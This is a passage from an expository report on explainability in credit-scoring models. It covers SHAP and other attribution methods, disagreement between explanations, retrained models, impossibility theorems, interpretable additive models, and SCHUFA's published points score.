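In Alonso and Carbó's brief *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), SHAP correctly ranked the most important feature first in a dataset with 76 features, but it ranked the true second and third features 10th and 15th. In another dataset, with 40 features, it ranked the true second and third features 3rd and 8th. Both rankings were roughly right overall. Across the datasets, SHAP was more accurate than permutation importance, especially for XGBoost, but the results varied considerably with the data and the model.

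These errors are hard to interpret because the model may not have learned what Alonso and Carbó knew to be true of the data. If XGBoost made little use of the true second feature, SHAP's low ranking of it was correct. The true ranking also depends on a judgment that a given amount of noise matters as much as the same amount of overlap. And the test covers average importance across all applicants, so it can't show how often an individual applicant would get the wrong reason.

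Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the features in the working paper's datasets were only weakly correlated. Features in real credit reports are more strongly correlated, so the test was also easier than real lending in this respect. The brief reports a correlation of 0.4 among the ten most important features in its dataset and says the method would need adapting for very high correlations.

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation is more useful for individual refusals because they compared the model's reasons with those from the true risk formula. They found few differences. Alonso and Carbó could have made a similar check by calculating Shapley values for the process that generated their data, which would have shown how much of the misranking came from the models and how much from the explanations.

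### Accurate reasons that make no sense

An explanation can match the model and still mislead the applicant if the model has learned something odd. McBurnett and colleagues give examples in a paper they presented at Edinburgh in 2021. They compared NeuroDecision, a neural network with a monotonic constraint on every feature, with models without such constraints. NeuroDecision belongs to their employer, Equifax, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

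Their most striking figures are the least informative. They trained a constrained and an unconstrained network to predict missed payments on subprime car loans, using the same 56 features. The two networks' reason codes differed in content or order 99.79% of the time. In an earlier comparison, a logistic regression that stood in for NeuroDecision gave different reasons from NeuroDecision's, or a different order, for 95% of consumers. Both figures count the same four reasons in a different order as a mismatch. The 95% figure supports a fair objection to explaining one model with another. But the two car loan networks were different models, so both sets of reasons could be accurate even though they differed.

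The individual cases are more worrying. The unconstrained network gave people higher scores for having larger amounts past due, which the team attributes to correlations between features. For one consumer, the top reason was the share of installment loans still unpaid, at 98%. Owing more would have raised the score in this model, though most people given that reason would conclude that they owed too much. A tool that reported the direction correctly could pass the perturbation test here, because the feature did affect the score.

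Unconstrained models also cause problems for lenders that find reasons by comparing an applicant with a perfect record. In one study, an XGBoost model trained on data from 45,000 customers of a European lender gave a score of 964 to a record with every feature set to what should have been its best value. Some real customers scored higher, partly because the model gave higher scores to people whose loan payments took up more of their income. With monotonic constraints in the expected directions, nobody can score higher than the perfect record.

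McBurnett and colleagues illustrate these problems with individual consumers but don't report how common the problems are. They conclude that the way lenders build their models is at fault, and a monotonic constraint would have prevented these particular reasons. They also claim that consumers who act on NeuroDecision's reasons will always improve their scores. That is true only if the action doesn't make any other feature worse, and closing a paid-off card, for example, may do so.

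## Why methods and retrained models disagree about the reasons

The tools that Blattner and Spiess tested often identified different features as the reasons for the same refusal. Better tools would remove only some of these conflicts, because two sound methods can explain the same model differently, and two equally accurate models can produce different reasons for the same person. Measures of faithfulness can also rank the same explanations differently.

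### Two methods, one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often got conflicting results. They cared whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, since LIME's results and Shapley values aren't directly comparable. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in the applicant's favor in another.

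The team turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same direction, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user chooses, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

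Suppose one method ranks delinquency, credit use and inquiries as the top three factors raising an applicant's risk, and another ranks credit use, delinquency and a short history. Feature agreement is two thirds because the lists share two of their three factors, but rank agreement is zero because neither shared factor has the same rank in both. For a denial letter, feature agreement matters more, because the law doesn't require lenders to say how much each reason counted.

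Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. The methods disagreed more on this dataset than on one of criminal defendants that has seven features, perhaps because a longer list of features gives them more ways to differ. They also disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression.

The methods fell into groups, and methods from different groups disagreed strongly. In one group, the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, agreed with a smoothed version of itself. In another, Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

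Two explanation methods can rank the reasons for the same logistic regression score differently. Suppose each recent inquiry adds 0.3 to the log-odds and each percentage point of credit use adds 0.02. For an applicant with three inquiries who uses 90% of their credit, ranking by gradient puts inquiries first, at 0.3 against 0.02. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's value puts credit use first, at 1.8 against 0.9. Both rankings are correct, because one more inquiry would hurt the applicant more than one more percentage point of credit use, but credit use contributes more to their current score.

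In a separate study, the team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or recency, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who encountered such conflicts at work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two measured faithfulness. Relying on intuition is risky for a lender because it favors explanations that leave out a model's odd behavior, such as the higher scores for larger past-due amounts that McBurnett and colleagues found.

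*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes another approach: training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more, with a setting that lets the developer control how much they disagree. The choice of method would then matter less, but two methods can agree and both name the wrong features.

### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Training usually involves some randomness. A neural network, for example, starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. If a lender trains the same design twice on the same data with different seeds, the two models may be equally accurate but treat individual applicants differently.

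Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how much the reasons differ between models. They used two credit datasets and one on car insurance, and trained 1,224 models on each, including logistic regressions and neural networks. They then compared two sets of models for each dataset. The first was 100 new models of the best design, differing only in the random seed. The second was the most accurate 3% of the original models, which could also differ in design. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people in each dataset and compared them between every pair of models within each set.

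The table gives the average chance, in percent, that switching models would change a person's explanation:

| Data | What differs between the models | Top three features or their directions change | A top-five feature reverses direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Seed only | 51 | 9 |
| Credit cards | Design and seed | 79 | 55 |
| Other borrowing | Seed only | 36 | 10 |
| Other borrowing | Design and seed | 60 | 29 |
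| Car insurance | Seed only | 43 | 1 |
| Car insurance | Design and seed | 77 | 24 |

Decisions changed much less often. If the lender or insurer accepted half the applicants, two models from the same set disagreed about only 4% to 13% of them. Models that agreed on a person's score didn't reliably agree on the reasons. On the card and insurance data, agreement on scores was almost unrelated to agreement on reasons, so a lender can't check that its reasons are stable by checking that its models give similar scores.

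These figures don't show how often a refusal letter would change. The top features could include strengths as well as weaknesses, and the 1,000 people included many whom a lender would accept. Brunet and colleagues also treated each month's payment record as a separate feature, though a lender would probably group them under one reason code. The reversals of direction are harder to dismiss. For one card customer, a month's payment record was a top-five feature that raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others, although the models mostly agreed on how risky the customer was.

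Correlated features cause part of the disagreement. Brunet and colleagues show for a simple linear model that the more closely two features are correlated, the more their weights can vary among models that fit almost equally well. Duplicate features on a scorecard cause the same problem.

Average importance is much more stable. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on Taiwanese credit card data, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features in each model by the average size of their Shapley values across all customers. The credit limit came first in 96 of the models, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. But one feature near the middle of the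 ranking ranged from 15th to 61st.

Lin and Wang's measure of overall agreement, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve because the feature that always came last marked customers who were eight months behind in April 2005, and only two of the 30,000 customers were that far behind. They advise lenders to look closely at any feature with an unstable rank before citing it to customers, although they didn't test individual explanations.

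*CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, reports a correlation of 0.996 between the average feature rankings for 2017 and 2018, with the same top five features. The borrowers' records had changed since the training period, especially their credit use. So average rankings can stay nearly the same when the borrowers or the random seed change, but neither result shows whether the reasons for one applicant's score would also stay the same.

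### Why no ranking can settle it

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are interchangeable enough, even a ranking of their average importance can't simultaneously reflect the model in use, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order.

Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry such similar information that some equally good models rely more on income and others rely more on the ratio. A ranking that reflects each model must put income first for some models and the ratio first for others, so it can't stay the same across all of them. Using one ranking for every model without reversing the order for some requires calling the two features tied, which leaves them unordered.

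The team found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also argue that whether a lender's letter cites income could be a coin flip. This claim goes further than the proof, which concerns average importance, not one person's reasons. The odds would also be even only if the features were interchangeable, and income and the debt ratio are not.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1% but left interchangeable features tied. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also proposes combining models. A lender that decides with one model can't use that average for its letters, because the reasons have to describe the model it used. It could instead score applicants with the average of all 25 models. If it averages their log-odds and keeps the same reference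 group, the combined model's Shapley values equal the average of the separate models' values, so the letters would be accurate as well as more stable.

### When the measures of faithfulness conflict

A lender might hope to choose between explanations by measuring which one is more faithful. But Shanklin and colleagues show that the answer can depend on the measure. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the measures put in opposite orders. They prove that this is true of every pair among three established measures:

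- Infidelity compares the change in score that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the amount the score falls if only the named features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the amount the score falls if someone removes the named features. Higher is better.

Their example has four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. Three explanations, labeled A to C here, assign different importance to the features, and each names the two it ranks highest:

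| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so it has no infidelity. But the two features it lists produce a score of only 1 on their own, so it is the worst on sufficiency. Explanation C is the best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, although removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. The rankings conflict because the features interact. This can happen without an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers the score in this example.

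Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is mistaken. A letter that cites recent delinquencies could mean that the applicant would have scored much better without them, or that the delinquencies were enough on their own to produce a bad score. Both are claims about the model, and neither a general requirement to be accurate nor more precise measurement would determine which one the letter makes.

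The two main tests in the FinRegLab study differ in a similar way. The perturbation test changes the named features, so it resembles comprehensiveness. The nearest-neighbor test keeps those features and lets the rest vary, so it is closer to sufficiency. This may partly explain why, for the logistic regression, the tools using positive Shapley values and LIME each did better on a different test. A lender choosing between the tools would have had to decide which test mattered more.

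### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's contribution can be no better than a guess at whether increasing the feature would increase the score. Many people nonetheless read a large positive contribution as a sign that it would. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference. It is linear if, in a model that is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own effect alone.

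Two invented models that use only credit use show the problem. Each cell gives the log-odds of default:

| Credit use | 10% (reference) | 30% | 50% (applicant) | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Model B | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

In both models, credit use contributes 2, which is the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. But if the applicant used slightly less credit, their predicted risk would fall in model A and rise in model B. The contribution depends on the reference, which may be far from the applicant, so it doesn't determine how a small change would affect the score.

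Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, then for any contribution of a feature and any behavior close to the applicant, some model has both. An analyst who sees only the contributions might use a rule to guess whether more of a feature raises or lowers the risk. If the rule is right at least 70% of the time for every model in which more of the feature raises the risk, it is right at most 30% of the time for some models in which more of the feature lowers it. The analyst could guarantee the same accuracy by ignoring the contributions and randomly guessing "raises" 70% of the time.

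This is a worst case, and the methods may work better on a lender's model. To test them in practice, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at finding which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

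In Blattner and Spiess's study, tools based on positive Shapley values clearly beat chance on credit models. The results from Bilodeau and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies set different tasks. Blattner and Spiess changed the four most important features together, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested features one at a time, including unimportant ones, and a method can do well at the first task and badly at the second.

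The theorems don't rule out every option. In a linear model, the contributions show how each feature affects the output. The gradient is reliable for very small changes. A monotonic constraint rules out models like B, so the lender knows in advance the direction of a feature's effect. But the lender still doesn't know whether a small change would help, because the curve could be flat near the applicant's value.

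Running the model repeatedly is the most dependable option. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, an analyst wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Specific questions need far fewer runs. To learn whether one fewer inquiry would have led to approval, a lender can change that number and run the model once.

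The theorems therefore concern the second test of understanding, which US letters don't have to meet. They are a reason against using contributions as advice, or as the basis for calling a factor "too high" or "too low" in a letter, but they don't show that Shapley values divide the gap incorrectly.

### How much of the disagreement matters

Grouping related features removes some of the conflicts. The better tools in the FinRegLab study agreed on about three of four reasons once the researchers used very broad groups, and the ties that Caraker and colleagues recommend also treat correlated features as a group. Grouping also has theoretical support. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature contributions can fail to describe even very simple functions when one set of features is correlated, and gives a positive result for group contributions.

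The most unstable feature in Lin and Wang's study recorded whether a customer was carrying a balance in one particular month. A lender that grouped it with the other months' payment records would probably never notice that its rank had changed. But grouping income with the debt ratio would make errors harder for the applicant to trace. Groups can still reverse direction, or interact in ways that make the measures of faithfulness conflict.

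Other conflicts arise because the methods calculate different things. One participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues declined to choose between two explanations, saying the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare someone with a baseline or to understand "the immediate local behavior". A lender can resolve such a conflict by deciding what applicants should learn from its letters, then choosing the method and the measure to match.

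That doesn't help with retrained models, where the question stays the same and each answer may be correct for its own model. An applicant could fix the problem named in one letter, reapply after the lender has retrained its model, and get a different reason for an otherwise unchanged record. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a lender who chooses both the model and the method has enough freedom to choose a convenient explanation.

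## Models built to be readable, compared with black boxes

A lender could avoid many of these disputes by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

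### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's central objection is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the people affected get a false account and have no way of knowing it. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can describe the wrong calculation. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it fairly well using race, and people who relied on the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first one used race.

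This argument works well against the proxy models that lenders once used for their letters, but less well against Shapley values, which divide up the difference between two scores from the lender's model rather than imitating the model. Rudin also objects that a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful, and this objection does apply to Shapley values. As an earlier example showed, credit use can have the same contribution in two models even though using slightly less credit would lower the risk in one and raise it in the other.

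Her practical objections draw on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, which some judges may not realize. Similarly, a loan officer who learns something new about a borderline applicant needs to know whether the score already reflects it.

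Rudin says simple and complex methods often do about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. At least for such data, she calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate, a belief that leads many people to accept these drawbacks. She adds that readable models help people find and fix faults in the data, a benefit that tests on a fixed dataset don't measure. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, reading the results and fixing the data faults she spotted helped more than the choice of algorithm, which changed performance by at most 1%.

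Rudin sees profit as the main obstacle to using readable models. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, but a company would find it hard to charge for such a simple model.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, held a contest in which researchers could test these claims. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. Each application had 23 features from credit bureau records. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. About half the borrowers in the data defaulted, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio.

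IBM entered a model with only two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes the software behind the entry, reports that the model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO had data scientists study each entry's explanations and then guess what the model would predict, and IBM's entry got the highest score. This test favored very short models, whose predictions are easier to anticipate. But two rules can only sort applicants into two groups, so a lender that wanted to tighten its cut-off slightly, or charge riskier borrowers more, would need a finer ranking.

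A team that included Rudin won a separate FICO award with a model that does rank applicants. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Lin and colleagues pointed out that the rules asked for explanations but didn't require a readable model. They wondered whether FICO would rather have a "secret sauce", and conceded that a fully readable model is usually unattractive to a business.

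### The two-layer additive model, step by step

The team gives a fuller account in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). The first step turns each feature into points, much as a scorecard does. One feature is an "external risk estimate", where higher numbers mean lower risk. An applicant gets 0.782 points for being below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. Everyone whose estimate is known also gets −1.094. Someone with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds, for a total of 1.799, while someone with 78 is below only the last, for a total of −0.326. The training procedure can't assign negative points to a threshold, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk.

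The second step sorts the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, of one to four related features each. One subscale contains three measures of how long the applicant has had credit. The model adds up the points in each subscale, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability of default for that subscale. For the person with an estimate of 33, the external risk subscale gives a probability of 81.9%.

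The last step combines the ten probabilities $r_1$ to $r_{10}$:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = b + \alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2 + \dots + \alpha_{10} r_{10}$$

None of the weights $\alpha$ can be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale always means a higher risk overall.

The team finds reasons by taking the two subscales that add most to this sum and the two largest factors within each. For one applicant, with a predicted default probability of 95.2%, delinquency added 1.973 and length of credit history added 1.947. The four factors were a recent delinquency, a share of never-delinquent accounts of 95% or less, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The last two are the same feature at two thresholds, so a letter based on this list would contain only three distinct reasons. The method also measures each subscale from a probability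 of zero, which no applicant has. A lender could use a more realistic baseline, but would have to choose which one.

The second layer makes the model harder to read than a scorecard. Converting points into a probability means that a feature's effect depends on the others in its subscale. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% to only 98%. The team also tested a version with a single layer, which simply adds up all the points. It did almost as well:

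| Model | Accuracy with banded features | Accuracy with original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6% | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The results in the first column typically varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the top five are practically tied. Cutting the features into bands helped more than the choice of algorithm. It helped XGBoost surprisingly much, since decision trees already set their own cut-offs, and XGBoost may not have been performing as well as it could on the original features. Even so, IBM's figure of about 74% for the best model suggests that accuracy could not have gone much higher, so Rudin's claim holds for this dataset.

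### Explainable boosting machines

Additive models are a broad family. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that scorecards are a special case, in which each feature's effect is a set of fixed points. An **explainable boosting machine** replaces the points with a curve that the software draws from the data:

$$\text{log-odds} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<q} f_{jq}(x_j, x_q)$$

Each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature. The terms in the second sum are optional, and each covers the joint effect of two features.

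*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how the software builds the curves. It fits a small tree using only the first feature, then another using only the second to correct the remaining errors, and so on through the list before starting again. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the features hardly matters, and training can take as many as ten thousand rounds. The software then adds up all the trees for each feature to form its curve. Ordinary boosting also adds up trees, but its trees mix features, so they can't be combined into one curve per feature.

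Without pairwise terms, a lender can find the reasons for a score by subtraction. If the curve for credit use is at 0.9 for the applicant and 0.2 for the reference applicant, credit use contributes 0.7 to the gap between their scores, whatever the values of the other features. Pairwise terms bring back the problem of dividing a shared effect, though only between two features at a time. An operator can plot each pairwise term as a colored grid, but ten features form 45 possible pairs and 87 features form 3,741.

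These grids are also easy to misread, because each one shows only a correction to the separate curves for two features. Schwartz and colleagues trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a US website through which people lent to each other until 2020. One grid gave a higher risk to people with high incomes and small loans than to people with low incomes and large loans, which the team says contradicts basic financial reasoning. But the separate curves for income and loan size ran in the expected directions, and such curves can outweigh the correction. With made-up numbers, if a high income adds −0.4 to the log-odds, a small loan adds −0.3 and the pair adds 0.2, the total is still −0.5. An operator should therefore check the sum before rejecting the model. Here it was easier to leave the pairs out, because including nine of them improved the team's measures of performance by at most 0.4%.

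On the Lending Club data, the explainable boosting machine had a 67.4% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The chance was 66.9% for XGBoost and 66.5% for logistic regression. Keeping only the ten most important of the 87 features made little difference. The three full models didn't get extensive tuning, so their order matters less than how close their scores are.

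### What monotonic constraints cost

A monotonic constraint restricts a model less than an additive form does. The software rejects any tree split that would move the score in the wrong direction, and limits the values in later branches so they can't violate the constraint. This prevents results such as the higher scores for larger past-due amounts that McBurnett and colleagues found. But features can still interact, so a lender using constrained XGBoost has to calculate Shapley values.

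Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used three popular programs to train constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets. He constrained only features with a clear expected direction. The table shows how much the constraints lowered, on average, a model's chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. The losses are relative, so a loss of 1% would turn a chance of 80% into 79.2%.

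| Data | Records | Features constrained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | about 1.05 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| US borrowers | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish companies | about 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German borrowers | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce predictive performance in large portfolios. That may be right, but the largest dataset also had only three constraints, so its size may not be why the loss was small. The German figure is too uncertain to help, because the test set had only 300 people. The Polish result gives the strongest reason for caution. Constraining most of the features there also increased the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%, which would matter to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

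### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

These comparisons mostly favor readable models, but public datasets are an easy test for them. The FICO data had 23 features that a bureau had already prepared. Lending Club's records are numerous, but they cover only loans the company had approved, and no model predicted defaults on them well. A complex model can't show much advantage if the data contain few complicated patterns.

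Black-box models can gain more accuracy with credit bureau files. In the FinRegLab and Stanford experiment, XGBoost was clearly more accurate than logistic regression. But it used about 15 times as many features, so some of the gap probably came from the extra information.

FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* compares XGBoost models with logistic regressions built from the same information. The researchers combined records from a national credit bureau with bank account data, built both models for each type of data, and tested them on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. FinRegLab (2025) reports that XGBoost was up to 2% more accurate and that this gain increased approvals.

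This result also gives a rough limit on how far an additive model would fall behind XGBoost. Logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, so a well-built additive model should normally do at least as well. If so, it would lose no more than about 2% against XGBoost on these data, and probably less. A direct comparison between modern additive models and XGBoost on a large lender's own records would be better evidence.

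Even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive for a bank with millions of customers. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates by Alonso and Carbó that machine learning could reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. Yet *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression remains the standard in regulated consumer lending, which suggests that many lenders haven't found the gain worth the trouble.

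### The economic argument for complex models

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that forcing lenders to use simple models can leave both lenders and regulators worse off. In their theory, a lender builds a model that is too complex for the regulator to read. The two also want somewhat different things; for example, the regulator may care more about equal treatment of minority applicants. The regulator could allow only models short enough to read in full, or it could allow complex models and check a short summary of each one.

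They prove that when the regulator and the lender disagree about how to score applicants, the first policy is better only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarize than the disagreement. If default depends on hundreds of details but the disagreement concerns only a few, the regulator does better by checking those few and leaving the rest to the lender.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit bureau files, with 518 features, for people who opened a credit card in 2012. The simple model was a linear regression on five features. For the complex models, they summarized each model's scores with a linear regression on five features and adjusted the model until the summary matched the regulator's target. One version of the summary used the features that best predicted repayment. The other, called targeted, used those most closely related to minority status. The table shows the difference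 in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants when the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Linear regression on five features | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.103 |

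The restricted boosted trees were more accurate than the simple model and gave more equal results. They also did better in a second test, in which the regulator worried about losses in a recession.

The result is a strong argument against five-feature models, but Rudin's position doesn't depend on them. The FICO entry used all 23 features and allowed their effects to be nonlinear, and an additive model could use many more. The regulator in the experiment also had its own ideal model, trained on the same data, from which Blattner and colleagues calculated the target. A real regulator might not have such a model. The summary also wouldn't help an applicant, since it describes average scores and not the reasons for one refusal. The experiment does show that people can check one property of a model without being able to read the rest of it.

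Companies that sell or use complex models argue that they can explain these models well enough. Upstart groups Shapley values into reasons, and Equifax constrains every feature of its neural network. Blattner and Spiess's tests give this defense some support, because the better tools did find features that mattered. But Chen and colleagues note that Equifax keeps both its method and its model secret. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons, even if the network is orderly.

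### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the EU court case, launched a score on March 17, 2026 that people can calculate themselves, according to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. The law firm PwC Legal says these criteria replaced about 250 data points, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) puts the earlier number at about 100.

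SCHUFA calls this the world's first "completely transparent" credit score. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled a problem gets 100, so the record still lowers their score by 164 points after they have paid. Having no current installment loans is worth up to 61 points, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that used its previous industry scores have switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026, and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Until then, applicants may add up a score that their lender doesn't use.

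In September 2026, Hesse reports, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA still offers other scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). In a continuing dispute about the past, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was considering in October how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its calculations, according to n-tv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

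Publishing the points hasn't satisfied everyone. In a report by Germany's federation of consumer organizations, vzbv (2026), people say their rating fell from very good to good or even sufficient although their finances hadn't changed. One called the change neither transparent nor justified. Old and new scores aren't comparable, which may account for some of the complaints. But a points list also doesn't show why a criterion is worth 264 points instead of 150, which people would need to know to judge whether the score is fair.

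SCHUFA's example weakens the claim that a company can't both sell a score and publish its formula. But we can't tell from it how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up. More complex scores are still sold, which may mean that some customers want information the twelve criteria leave out.

### Equally accurate models, different curves

The complaints about SCHUFA's weights suggest, more generally, that a person can read every curve in an additive model and still draw the wrong conclusion about why people default. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training these generalized additive models (GAMs) and found that equally accurate methods could produce different or even contradictory patterns from the same data.

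This can happen when features are correlated. Suppose that large card debts and large monthly payments nearly always occur together. In one model, a large debt adds 2 to the log-odds and a large payment adds nothing. In another, the debt adds 3 and the payment subtracts 1. The two models give almost everyone the same score, so they fit the data about equally well. But only the second would lead an operator to think that large payments are a sign of safety. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several kinds of this ambiguity and urges researchers to be careful about calling such models interpretable.

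Pairwise terms add another kind of ambiguity, because developers can move part of either feature's separate curve into the grid for the two features without changing any score. They need a convention for dividing effects between the curves and the grid, and the graphs an operator sees depend on that convention.

Using fewer features reduces the overlap, but Chang and colleagues found that models with very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A short list of features may work for most borrowers and still leave out the one that makes an unusual borrower safe. Chang and colleagues preferred additive models built from trees, which include explainable boosting machines.

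Black boxes have the same problem, as Brunet and colleagues showed by retraining models, but it is harder to see in them. With additive models, a developer can train twenty versions, plot their debt curves on one chart, and see which parts stay stable. The problem doesn't affect the letter to the applicant in the same way, because once the lender has chosen a comparison, it can read the reasons directly from the model it used.

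### The task or the form?

On the FICO data, the additive model and XGBoost performed the same narrow task on the same applicants with nearly the same accuracy. A person can work through the additive model by hand, but not XGBoost. Since the task was identical, this difference must come from the additive model's restricted form.

The narrow task may still be why a credit model can be restricted this way without losing much accuracy. Because the model predicts only one thing, experts can say in advance which features should matter and in which direction, and developers can divide each feature into sensible ranges. But a single task isn't enough, because the features also have to be meaningful. In an image recognizer, adding up a separate effect for each pixel would work badly, since a pixel means little without its neighbors. Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features,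 and Chen and colleagues attribute their success to such features. Each of FICO's 23 features already made sense by itself, so the model didn't have to construct better ones.

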